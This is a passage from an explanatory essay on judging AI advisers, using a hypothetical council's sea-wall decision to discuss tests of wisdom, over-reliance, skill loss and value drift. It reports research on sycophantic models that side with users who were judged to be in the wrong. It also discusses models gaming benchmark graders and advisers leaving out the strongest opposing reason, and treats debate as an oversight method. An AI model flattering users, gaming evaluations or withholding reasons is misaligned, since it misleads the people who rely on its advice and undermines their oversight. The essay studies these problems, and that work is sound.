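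This looks like the most practical of the proposals, and a council would benefit from both skills even if they didn't amount to wisdom. But the callous planner would score well on both. The approach is also limited by what the people who build the datasets already know. They can include the village that loses its beach because somebody noticed that walls stop sand from drifting, but they would miss any side effect that nobody has noticed.

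*Designing Artificial Wisdom: GitWise and AlphaWise* also suggests training a system on biographies, so that it learns which ways of making decisions worked best for different kinds of people in different circumstances. But biographies are a biased sample. If a thousand people stake everything on a venture with a one in a hundred chance of success, about ten will succeed, and those ten are the most likely to have biographies written about them, so a model trained on these books could learn that staking everything works.

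### Testing the reasoning

A test of an AI adviser could measure its reasoning, how people rate its advice, whether users still endorse the advice later, or what happens to those who follow it.

To test an AI system's reasoning, Johnson and colleagues would start with tasks psychologists already use to measure wisdom in people. The tester presents a social dilemma, or a choice between things that can't be measured on a common scale, and asks what should happen next. Raters score the response against criteria fixed in advance. AI systems would need new cases, because the originals appear in training data. The cases would also need to be detailed, because wisdom depends on context. Another model could score the responses if its scores matched human raters' scores. Some cases should concern the system's own conduct, such as whether to carry out an ethically debatable request.

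In early 2026 this was a proposal without results. It would also face a general problem with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that AI researchers mostly treat benchmark results as equivalent to the ability being tested. If graders reward mentioning other people's perspectives, a model can learn to mention the tenants in every answer without letting their perspective affect its recommendation.

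### Rating the advice

Researchers have more evidence on how people rate advice. *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Chahal and colleagues, 2026) used 50 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline. For each post, it compared two highly rated human replies, including the top-voted one, with replies from two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5. The 161 raters, who didn't know where the replies came from, were teachers, coaches, counsellors and human resources staff. The paper calls them experts but acknowledges that they may not technically qualify.

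Both models beat the top Reddit reply overall, and their lead grew when raters considered which reply would do the most good over several months. GPT-4o scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on almost every measure, but GPT-5 was rated less sycophantic. Kumar and colleagues conclude that progress on general benchmarks need not produce better advice, which is plausible, but their evidence is weak. The difference between the two models was not statistically significant when raters ranked whole replies, and the comparison covers only one pair of models, both now superseded, on one kind of problem.

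In a second study, 49 raters compared edited replies to 25 of the posts. Human replies revised by a language model ranked best overall, while GPT-4o replies revised by a model ranked best for long-term benefit. Length may explain part of this, though raters may have been rewarding thoroughness instead. The human replies averaged 113 words before editing and 317 after a model had revised them freely. When the model followed suggestions from the first study's raters, the revised replies averaged only 120 words and came last in both rankings.

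Advice on self-discipline is also easier to give than advice on whether to give up two streets. *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?* (Terwiesch and Meincke, 2023) tested harder questions, using 20 dilemmas from the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". One reader had hidden a trust fund from their spouse for years. Another described four friends who had to share two Taylor Swift tickets. The researchers gave GPT-4 one sample of writing by the columnist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, so that it could copy his style, then compared its advice with his. People recruited online judged the AI's advice more useful in 60 per cent of comparisons. Business students and a panel of 18 academics and clergy showed no significant preference.

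*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) added an experiment with 642 new participants, again using GPT-4 and the same dilemmas. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, the team ran its studies in 2023 and 2025.

| What participants saw | Preferred the human expert |
|---|---|
| The dilemma only | 72.6% |
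| Both answers, with their sources | 53.2% |
| Both answers, without their sources | 46.3% |

Meincke and colleagues conclude that people become less averse to AI advice once they see how good it is. However, the group in the first row was asked whom they would rather get advice from, while the other groups were asked which piece of advice was more useful. A person could find the AI's answer more useful and still prefer to get advice from a human. The last two rows offer a cleaner comparison, and they suggest that naming the source changed about 7 per cent of choices. Participants in *Me vs. the machine?* also rated ChatGPT's advice as less effective and lower in quality when they knew its source than when they believed another online worker had written it.

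Even blind ratings can favour advice because it is persuasive or matches common opinion, and this matters more for long-run decisions. Terwiesch reports that Appiah attributed the result to the AI's persuasiveness and its ability to find a "cultural average". That average is a good guide to sharing concert tickets, but it would have been a poor guide to managing salt marsh in a town where everyone thought the marsh was wasteland.

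### Later endorsement and outcomes

Terwiesch and Meincke would have liked to ask the people who wrote to the column about the advice, but the letters were anonymous, so raters had to imagine being in the writers' place. Nobody found out whether the man with the trust fund told his spouse or, if he did, whether he was glad. In a better test, researchers would return to users after a year, explain what had happened since, give them the best case against the advice and ask whether they still approved of it. This would catch flattery that felt good at the time. Users' approval could still be misleading, because people tend to defend choices they have already made and the advice may have changed what they care about.

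To test advice without relying on anyone's approval of it, researchers could give it to a randomly chosen half of a group and compare how the two halves fare. Kumar and colleagues measured only opinions of the advice. They cite a 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues whose title says that people readily follow personal advice from AI but that it does not improve their well-being.

Testing advice about sea walls this way would take an enormous trial. Suppose an adviser had a large benefit, raising the proportion of towns with a good result from 60 to 70 per cent. Researchers would need about 350 towns with the adviser and 350 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold of significance, and they would have to wait 80 years for the results.

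### When the adviser is wiser than its judges

Johnson and colleagues ask, without answering, whether AI wisdom might exceed human wisdom, and if so, "how would we humans know?" When nobody can look up the right answer, people judge advice by comparing it with their own views. A wiser adviser will sometimes disagree with them because it has noticed something they missed, but they can't tell from the disagreement alone whether the adviser is wiser or mistaken.

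Suppose the council and an adviser answer the same yes-or-no questions. The council is right with probability *j*, the adviser is right with probability *a*, and their mistakes are independent. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong.

P(agree) = *ja* + (1 − *j*)(1 − *a*)

If the council is right 70 per cent of the time, an adviser that is right 90 per cent of the time will agree with it on 66 per cent of questions. An adviser that guesses at random will agree on 50 per cent. So agreement gives the council some help in recognising a good adviser. But an adviser that just repeats the council's views will agree every time, so a council that chose its adviser by agreement would choose that one.

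When the council and the adviser disagree, the good adviser is right 79 per cent of the time and the guesser 30 per cent. Whether the council should give way therefore depends on how good the adviser is, which the council was trying to find out.

On some questions most people make the same mistake. If the council is right only 40 per cent of the time, the good adviser agrees with it on 42 per cent of questions and the guesser agrees on 50 per cent, so the better adviser now looks worse. There is some evidence that people judge advice by how well it fits their expectations. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* found that participants considered intuitive recommendations more credible than counterintuitive ones, particularly when the risk was high, whether the advice came from a nurse or an AI.

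However, people often recognise good ideas they could never have had. A councillor who would not have thought of a low wall with strong foundations can see why it is clever once an engineer explains it. The recognition problem is serious only where an adviser can't show why its advice is good, so the practical question is how much it can show.

**Past decisions.** Testers could give an adviser the information a council had in 1930 and compare its recommendation with what happened. The model's training data must not include the outcome. Meincke and colleagues dealt with this by using dilemmas published after GPT-4's release, and Kumar and colleagues repeated part of their own study on 20 newer posts. For a decision made in 1930, developers would need a model trained only on older text, which would be a different system from the one on sale. As with London's flood plan, nobody can see what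 would have happened if the council had chosen differently. Still, this is the only test here that covers eighty years, although the sea behaved differently then.

**Consistency checks.** The council can ask the same question twice, first as a taxpayer who wants to leave the two streets outside and then as a tenant who wants to stay. If the recommendation changes with the asker, the adviser is probably flattering them. The council can also look for reports that value the same thing differently, such as one that recommends spending 12 million to save the beach and another that advises against spending 5 million on it. These checks already work, for decisions over any time span, and don't require a judge wiser than the adviser. They can expose a bad adviser, but an adviser that passes isn't necessarily good, since the callous planner would give everybody the same answer.

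**Short-run consequences.** An adviser that recommends surveying the foundations can be proved right within weeks. A record of such successes is good evidence that it understands practical matters, but short-run results can be misleading on the main question. After ten years, building nothing will usually look like the best option, because the town will have spent nothing on construction and probably won't have had a major flood. If developers selected an adviser for its ten-year results, it would learn to recommend delay.

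**Experts can check an adviser's explanations.** Delaney's case for careful reasoners over intuitive ones, in *Tentatively against making AIs "wise"*, depends on this test. He would let simpler AI systems help with the checking, while people continue to rely on their own moral intuitions. If an adviser argues that lorries couldn't reach the low wall to raise it, an engineer can check the road. The argument can be sound even if it isn't what led the model to its recommendation. This test suits long-run decisions better than the others because the council can examine an argument about year 80 today. But experts can only check the reasons they receive, and an adviser could leave out the strongest opposing reason. The test also rules out advice whose reasons people can't follow, which may include some of the wisest advice.

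**Debate.** A second adviser could supply the missing reasons. In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides between them. The hope is that false arguments are easier to expose than to defend. Hubinger (2020) compares debate with other methods in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. Johnson and colleagues suggest having independently trained debaters cross-examine an AI system's reasoning before anyone accepts its output.

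Khan and colleagues tested debate in 2024 with questions about stories that the judges had not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time after watching two models debate, compared with 60 per cent without any help. But every question had a right answer in a text that the debaters could quote, and no such text exists for year 80. Debaters trained on similar material may also share a blind spot, in which case neither will point it out. And if they disagree about whether the beach matters more than the churchyard, there may be no error for either to expose, and the council would still have to decide after hearing the best case for each.

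Johnson and colleagues accept that nobody can fully evaluate an AI system's wisdom in advance, and conclude that people should introduce such systems slowly. The council could begin with decisions that it can reverse, such as which drains to clear first, and give the adviser harder questions as its record grows. However, a good record on drains might not show how well the adviser would handle the decision about the wall.

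## Over-reliance on AI advice

Over-reliance means following advice when one's own judgement, or more checking, would have done better. If an AI adviser gives councillors good answers about drains for two years, they will probably check its work less each month. This is sensible for drains, but if they carry the habit over to decisions about a sea wall, they may accept a wrong answer that an afternoon of checking would have caught.

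Over-reliance has little to do with how often somebody asks for advice. A council that consults an AI adviser once in ten years and signs whatever comes back may be relying on it far too much. A harbour master who checks the tide tables every morning trusts them and defers to them over his own guess, but he isn't over-relying on them, because the tables have a long record of being right about this kind of question.

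Experimenters usually work with a simpler definition. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), which examines how researchers measure reliance, over-reliance means accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance is the ability to tell correct from incorrect advice and act accordingly. This is easy to apply when the researcher knows the correct answers. But it is harsh on users, because accepting a mistake counts as over-reliance even if no reasonable amount of checking would have found it. It also doesn't fit the decision about whether to give up two streets, which has no established correct answer. *Show me the evidence* (2026) uses a wider definition that includes handing a decision to an AI system when that is inappropriate. By that standard, the council could over-rely on its adviser about the streets even if most people later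 approved of the result.

Agreeing with an adviser is also different from relying on it, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out. A councillor who votes for the low wall after the adviser recommends it may have favoured it all along. Researchers can find out by asking for her view first. If the answer is a number, they can then calculate the weight of advice:

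W = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The weight of advice, W, is the change in a person's estimate after hearing advice, divided by the gap between her first estimate and the adviser's. If she first expects the sea to rise 40 centimetres, the adviser says 60 and she settles on 55, W is 15/20, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted it. Whether 0.75 is too high depends on how good she and the adviser each are at this kind of estimate.

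### When checking helps

Suppose an adviser answers yes-or-no questions and is right 80 per cent of the time. A user who catches half of its mistakes and wrongly overrides 10 per cent of its correct answers is right on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82 per cent of questions, slightly more than if she had followed the adviser every time. If another user also catches half of the mistakes but wrongly overrides 25 per cent of the correct answers, he is right on only 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 70 per cent, and would have done better to follow the adviser every time.

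In general, if the adviser is right with probability *a*, and the user catches a share *c* of its mistakes and wrongly overrides a share *w* of its correct answers, the user's accuracy is

A = *a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Checking beats simple acceptance only if (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *aw*. As the adviser improves, there are fewer mistakes to catch and more correct answers to spoil. For a user who catches half of the mistakes, the limits are:

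| Adviser is right | Checking does harm if the user overrides more than this share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| 80% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 5.6% |
| 95% | 2.6% |
| 99% | 0.5% |

Real users can fall well outside these limits. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment with an adviser that was right 75 per cent of the time. Participants overrode about 39 per cent of its wrong answers and 28 per cent of its right ones, so they were right in at most about 64 per cent of trials. Telling them to be more sceptical might have made their results worse, because they were already rejecting a good deal of the good advice.

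### A thousand towns with one adviser

Suppose that 1,000 towns have to decide whether a cheap concrete will survive 80 years of salt water. If each town relies on its own engineers and independently has a 30 per cent chance of getting it wrong, about 300 towns will get it wrong, and almost always between 260 and 340. If all 1,000 towns instead follow one adviser that is right 80 per cent of the time, there is an 80 per cent chance that no town gets it wrong and a 20 per cent chance that they all do.

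When all 1,000 towns follow the same adviser, the average number of failed walls falls from 300 to 200, so each town improves its own odds. The country might still prefer 300 failures, because the national government can rebuild 300 towns with help from the other 700, whose walls also show which concrete works. If the shared advice is wrong and all 1,000 walls fail, the government can't rebuild every town.

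When towns check an adviser's answers themselves, they limit how many fail at once if the adviser is wrong, a benefit that no single town sees. If each of 1,000 towns independently catches half of the adviser's mistakes and wrongly overrides 10 per cent of its correct answers, about 100 towns fail when the adviser is right and about 500 when it is wrong. That worst case is half as bad as if every town had followed the adviser. If the adviser is right 80 per cent of the time, the average is 180 failures. If towns instead override 25 per cent of correct answers, the average rises to 300, the same as with no adviser, but the worst case is still about 500.

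These figures assume that the towns don't all miss the same mistakes. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) treats a high correlation between human and AI errors as a sign of shared blind spots. Engineers who learned their trade from the AI adviser, or who check its advice with another model trained on the same textbooks, will tend to miss the same mistakes.

The example is extreme, because towns stand on different soils and ask different questions, so one adviser's mistakes would rarely affect all of them. Shared failure is also older than AI, since towns have long copied one another's building codes. But it is worse for long-run decisions because the mistakes take longer to appear. If an adviser gives everybody bad advice about headaches, the first few patients may reveal the mistake and its developers can correct it. If it gives bad advice about walls, the other 999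 may already be thirty years old when the first one crumbles.

### How people use the advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. The trial used a representative sample of 2,302 people in the United Kingdom. Most participants spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of the control group. Well-being among those who had discussed a problem was slightly lower than in the control group straight after the conversation, and no different at the follow-up.

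The researchers also used a model to grade how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each piece of advice was. More than 60 per cent of participants said they had followed advice with high or very high stakes, and the researchers found no reliable link between the stakes of the advice and whether people followed it.

The trial is better evidence of influence than of over-reliance. The advice was rarely unsafe, and nobody established whether participants would have done better without it. Participants may also have misremembered or exaggerated what they did. The result on stakes is the most relevant for a council, which ought to be more careful before a step it can't undo. But participants may have checked high-stakes advice thoroughly before following it, which the trial did not measure.

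In a trial with nearly 1,300 people, those who used a language model made no better medical decisions than those who used web searches or their own judgement. The University of Oxford calls it the largest user study of language models for medical decisions by the public. Participants read scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man who gets a severe headache after a night out. They then identified what might be wrong and decided what to do, for example see a family doctor or go to hospital. Their responses could be compared with correct answers.

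The models did well on medical tests without human users, so the problem lay in how users and models communicated. Users often didn't know what information to give. Small changes in wording produced very different answers, and many replies mixed good and bad advice that users struggled to tell apart. A town clerk might have even more difficulty than a patient with a headache, who can at least say where it hurts, because the clerk may not know that the age of the foundations matters. An adviser that asks questions could reduce this problem.

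Both trials studied single sessions, but Otis and colleagues followed real decisions over several months in Kenya. They recruited 640 small business owners, including some who ran car washes and food businesses, and gave half of them a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp between May and November 2023, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports that the adviser had no detectable average effect on revenues and profits. It made businesses that had been doing badly perform nearly 10 per cent worse, while those that had been doing well may have gained more than 15 per cent. The two groups seemed to ask similar questions and get similar advice, but they differed in which advice they put into practice.

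The Kenyan trial is the closest of the three to the council's situation, because running a business is open-ended and the owners decided for themselves what to do. It suggests that an adviser could help well-run towns and harm badly run ones. The subgroup results are less certain than the average, and newer models have long since replaced GPT-4. But some owners chose badly even though they could see their takings each week, and a council planning for year 80 has no such feedback.

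### Flattery

A user who checks advice against her own opinion will not find any mistakes if the adviser simply repeats that opinion. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, the preprint of their study in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how such agreement affects people's judgement. They began with posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the 11 models they tested told the writer that he or she was not in the wrong in 51 per cent of these cases.

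Two experiments with 1,604 people followed. In one, participants imagined themselves in a dispute of this kind and read either a flattering or a more critical reply. In the other, they spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict of their own with a model that the researchers had set up to be flattering or not. People who got the flattering version rated themselves as more in the right, by about two points on a seven-point scale in the imagined disputes and one point in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or put things right, but more willing to use the model again.

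Cheng and colleagues call this dependence, but they measured intentions just after the conversation, so the experiments don't show that people come to depend on such a model over months. The flattering replies also mentioned the other person and that person's point of view less often, which is a more useful finding for the council. Even a completely accurate adviser could mislead a councillor in the same way, by leaving the tenants out of its reply. Unlike the other person in a family quarrel, the people who will live in the town in year 70 can't object to being left out.

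### Loss of skill

Over-reliance can also reinforce itself. If people lose the ability to do a task, they will catch fewer of the AI's mistakes, and then they have more reason to follow its advice.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, participants worked through fraction problems, and some of the participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions, so participants could ask it for the answers. The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning. People who had used it solved 57 per cent of the last three problems, against 74 per cent for people who had worked alone. Part of this gap may be an artefact, because the researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three practice problems. This removed weak participants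 who had worked alone but kept weak ones who had copied from the AI.

The second experiment avoided this by testing everybody at the start. The gap shrank but remained statistically significant.

| Group | Final problems solved without help |
|---|---|
| No AI at any point | 77% |
| Access to AI, all participants | 71% |
| Used it mainly to get answers | 65% |
| Used it for hints or explanations | 76% |
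| Had access but didn't use it | 89% |

Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the last three rows don't prove that asking for answers caused the drop, although the groups had scored about equally in the first test. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found something similar with logic puzzles. People asked for help more when it cost less, and those who asked did worse once it was gone.

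Sessions in the fraction experiments lasted about 15 minutes, so the results probably reflect missed practice rather than damage to an existing skill. Missed practice may be the more serious problem for a town, because over 80 years it will elect councillors who have never read a planning document without an adviser and so never acquired the skill.

Evidence from medicine covers longer periods and is mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Polish study in which Budzyń and colleagues looked at 19 experienced doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI that points out possible growths, the doctors found adenomas, which can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without AI. The study wasn't randomised, so a change in the patients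 might explain the fall.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) compared the performance of 13 doctors in Norway before, during and after a period of using such a system, over 5,013 examinations. The doctors found growths of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7 per cent of examinations before they had the system and 30.0 per cent after they stopped using it. Less experienced doctors found more while they were using it, but the improvement did not reliably last. The Norwegian result weakens the Polish one but does not refute it, because it comes from only 13 doctors and the two studies counted different kinds of growth.

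These doctors could also maintain their skill by using it every week. A council gets very little practice at judging sea walls, with or without AI, but it can practise noticing when a brief has left somebody out or a cost looks too low.

### If the adviser is better, why not defer?

Once an AI adviser has better judgement than its users, overriding its advice will probably introduce more errors than it corrects, which suggests that users should stop doing so. Research on people working with AI partly supports this conclusion.

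*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, most of which used older kinds of AI than chatbots. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64, a difference measured in standard deviations) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination usually beat both when people were better than the AI, but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

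| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest this is probably because people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them absent from the earlier analysis. People with AI did better than people alone (effect size 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (−0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes could be used for the second comparison. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only small samples of their work. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a similar result from medicine, where doctors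 scored a median of 74 per cent on diagnostic reasoning without GPT-4 and 76 per cent with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

So if an AI adviser has a better record than the council's engineers at forecasting construction costs, the council should usually accept its forecast unchanged. This doesn't extend to everything the adviser might recommend. Researchers could establish that the AI was better in the experiments because they could score the answers, but nobody can do this for forecasts of the town's state in year 80. The council may also have information that the adviser lacks. If a pumping station worker knows that a drain backs up at high tide, the council should give the adviser that fact and ask again, since users spoil good advice by overriding it on a hunch.

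### Deferring about right and wrong

There may be something wrong with deferring on moral questions even to a reliable adviser. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), the philosopher Alison Hills imagines Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat but realises that it raises moral questions. She asks a friend instead of thinking them through, and when the friend says that eating meat is wrong, she believes it. Many people find this odd, though they wouldn't find it odd if she asked the friend when a train leaves.

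Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but thinks she lacks moral understanding, which means grasping why it is wrong, being able to explain this in her own words, and working out what follows in similar cases. Hills thinks people need this understanding to do the right thing reliably and for the right reasons, and to justify themselves to others. If the council protects the two streets simply because an adviser tells it to, it won't be able to explain the reason to the taxpayers who pay for the longer wall, or say whether the same reason applies to the caravan park next door.

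In *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009), Sarah McGrath treats the oddness of deferring to others on moral questions as a puzzle. If there are moral facts, some people are presumably better than others at finding them, and deferring to those people should be as reasonable as deferring to a doctor. In later work she discusses one possible difference. People can check a weather forecaster against the weather, but they have no similar independent check on a moral adviser, because they can only judge the advice by their own moral views.

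David Enoch argues in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) that people who follow their own moral judgement, despite good reason to think someone else's is more reliable, accept a higher risk of wronging others. A tenant would probably prefer a council that protects her home from flooding without understanding why it should over one that thinks hard about the decision and causes her home to flood.

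This is a strong argument when the council has to act at once and has good evidence that the adviser's judgement is better. Such evidence is hard to get, for the reason McGrath gives, and long-run decisions tend to leave more time. A council that will not sign anything for two years can ask the adviser for its reasons, put them to the tenants and the taxpayers, and keep asking until it either understands the recommendation or finds a fault in it. This approach is close to the "epistemic heed" that Tsai and Ku propose, and it can give the council both the adviser's insight and an explanation for the public. It would not protect the council from advice that slowly changes what its members care about, because they would judge the reasons by their new values.

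### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to ask for the user's view before showing the advice. *First Impressions* (2026) supports this indirectly, with an experiment on AI summaries of customer reviews. The summaries had the most influence when they were negative and when people saw them first. People who had already read the original reviews often didn't change their minds.

Councillors who write down their own views first should therefore be harder to sway. But first opinions are hard to shift whether or not they are right, so the council would also reject more good advice. That seems acceptable for the decision about the two streets, which the councillors need to understand themselves. It is harder to justify for a forecast of concrete prices.

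Another remedy is for the adviser to show how uncertain it is. Suppose it is still right 80 per cent of the time overall, but marks 60 per cent of its answers as confident, and is right on 95 per cent of those and 57.5 per cent of the rest. A user who would be right on 70 per cent of the rest can accept the confident answers and decide the others herself. Her accuracy is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 85 per cent, which is higher than either of the users described at the start achieved by checking everything.

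Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis found that showing confidence levels or explanations made no significant difference. Their 2026 analysis links explanations to larger improvements over people alone, but it can't show that the explanations caused them. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants that help explain these mixed results. Explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them took less effort than doing the task. An engineer can check a claim about a road, but she can't check an explanation of how the national government will behave in year 60. There is also no track record for judging a confidence level for year 80.

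Designers can also use cognitive forcing functions, which make it harder to accept advice without thinking, for example by withholding the answer or making the user commit to a judgement first. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues found that forcing reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. The more forcing improved people's decisions, the less they tended to like or trust the system. It was also most helpful to people who already enjoy effortful thinking, who may not be the ones who need it.

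Later results are weaker. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts, some with planted errors. One group first identified the assumptions behind each plan, another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither. People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often, but they differed significantly only from the "what if" group, and no exercise group reliably did better than the control group. When the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group was less accurate than the control group, which conflicts with their main conclusion. *AI Watchdog* also cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing designs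 failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations.

A council can organise its work in ways that a single user can't. Two councillors could study the wall without the AI adviser while two others use the adviser, and the four could compare their conclusions before the vote. The council could also make a few small decisions each year unaided, such as which drains to clear first, and look at the adviser's answers afterwards. This would occasionally leave a drain blocked, but the council would find out whether its members could still catch a mistake.

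## Value drift: when advice changes what people care about

Checking an AI adviser's recommendations gives a councillor little protection if the adviser gradually changes what she cares about.

Value drift happens when a process that a person or society would not endorse changes what they care about. Suppose a councillor gives a household in year 70 a weight of 0.2, compared with 1 for a household today. Two years later, she gives the year-70 household a weight of about 0.7.

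In one version of those two years, she comes across the argument that people shouldn't count less for being born later, just as they shouldn't count less for living on a low-lying street. She has always believed the part about streets. She tries the argument on a colleague who disagrees, visits a village whose last council left it a crumbling sea wall, and changes her mind about people born later.

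In the other version, she reads an AI adviser's summaries of 100 council papers. Each summary opens with what a plan would do for future residents and mentions the cost to present taxpayers only in the last line. Every sentence is true, but none gives her a reason to care more about future residents. If a journalist asked when she changed her mind, she would probably say she had always felt this way.

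Only the summaries cause value drift, although she ends up with the same weight in both versions. The new weight may even be better than her old one. A change in values counts as moral progress if the new values are better, so drift can produce progress by accident.

People can learn something new without changing their values. If engineers doubled their estimate of the damage in year 70, she might vote for a higher wall while caring about that year's residents as much as before. Her vote alone wouldn't show whether her beliefs or her values had changed, and most experiments on AI influence have the same limitation.

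Persuasion can change values openly. A campaigner who tells the councillor why she should care more about future residents gives her the chance to disagree. Manipulation deliberately bypasses her judgement, for example if a wall-building contractor had paid to set the order of the summaries. Drift can happen without anyone intending it. The raters who scored the adviser's answers during training may have liked summaries that opened with future generations.

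### How small shifts add up

A simple formula shows how 100 summaries could have a large effect when no single one does.

w(n) = a − (a − w₀)(1 − s)ⁿ

Here w₀ is the councillor's original weight for a household in year 70, a is the weight implicit in the adviser's summaries, s is the share of the remaining gap that one consultation closes, and w(n) is her weight after n consultations. Suppose w₀ is 0.2, a is 0.8 and s is 2 per cent, which is an illustrative rate, not a measured one. The first consultation moves her from 0.2 to 0.212, a change she could hardly notice. After 100 consultations she has closed 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent, of the gap, and her weight is 0.72.

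That is enough to change her vote on, for example, a scheme that would cost 50 million now and prevent 100 million of damage in year 70. She would oppose it at her original weight, which counts the damage as 20 million, but support it at her new weight, which counts the damage as 72 million. Her vote would change at about the 35th consultation, and nothing in that week's summary would explain why.

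The calculation assumes that nothing pulls her back between consultations, though neighbours, newspapers and voters probably would. It also assumes that the adviser's own weighting stays the same.

### Models that learn from the people they influence

In practice, the adviser's weighting may change too. Developers train new models on what people write and which answers they prefer, and many of those people have been using older models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines whether this feedback loop could lead to "lock-in", a state in which a set of ideas, values or beliefs becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives dwindle or disappear.

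Their mathematical model concerns a group trying to estimate an unknown quantity. In the town, 100 residents might be estimating the height of the century's worst flood, each from private and imperfect measurements. They report their beliefs to an AI adviser, which combines them and announces the result. The residents take the announcement for independent information, although it contains their own earlier reports, so they count the same evidence twice. They then report their revised beliefs, and the double counting starts again. The loop feeds on itself if

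(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

N is the number of participants, including the adviser. λ₁ is how much the adviser trusts each resident's report, and λ₂ is how much each resident trusts the adviser's. A value of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value.

With 100 residents, the threshold is reached when both kinds of trust equal 0.1. A piece of evidence then keeps a tenth of its weight when it passes to the adviser, and a tenth of that when it passes to each resident. Across all 100 residents, this adds up to the original weight. If both kinds of trust rise to 0.11, the total grows by 21 per cent with each round trip and is nearly seven times the original after ten. Early errors then outweigh new measurements. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group settles on the truth below the threshold but not above it, where its confidence keeps growing anyway.

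The threshold looks very low for a system with millions of users, but people tend to trust a source less as the group behind it gets larger. A poll of five million strangers may influence someone less than a talk with five friends. People also check facts, and models have some abilities that don't come from their users' opinions. The proof covers only quantities that have a true value. There may be no true weight for a household in year 70, but an echo could still make a town very sure of one, and the town couldn't learn from a flood that it was wrong.

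Training a separate model for each person wouldn't necessarily help, since this only shrinks the echo chamber to one user. For the personal models that Gwern proposes, N is 2, so the feedback loop reinforces itself if λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1. That requires at least one side to give the other's views more weight than its own. A model that keeps training on its user's emails, including those it helped to write, might well do so.

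Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, each playing a person with an opinion. Another copy played a trusted authority that got its beliefs from those 100. Opinions on all four topics, including whether a falling population is good for the young, converged near one end of the scale. This shows that the loop can operate through ordinary language as well as equations. But the simulated people never received new evidence, and they were all the same model, which may be more inclined than real people to agree with an authority.

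The team looked for evidence from real people in WildChat, a year of conversations between about 167,000 users and several versions of ChatGPT. They measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were, focusing on those related to morality, politics or religion. If the loop exists, variety should fall over time, and fall faster whenever a version trained on newer human data replaces an old one. Variety fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. The trend did turn downwards at all three version changes they could study. When they followed the most active 1 per cent of users individually, all six measures suggested a loss of variety, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

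Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and aren't certain why the drops occurred. What people type is also an imperfect measure of what they care about, since someone who stops asking a chatbot about religion may be as devout as before.

### Opinions that move and mostly move back

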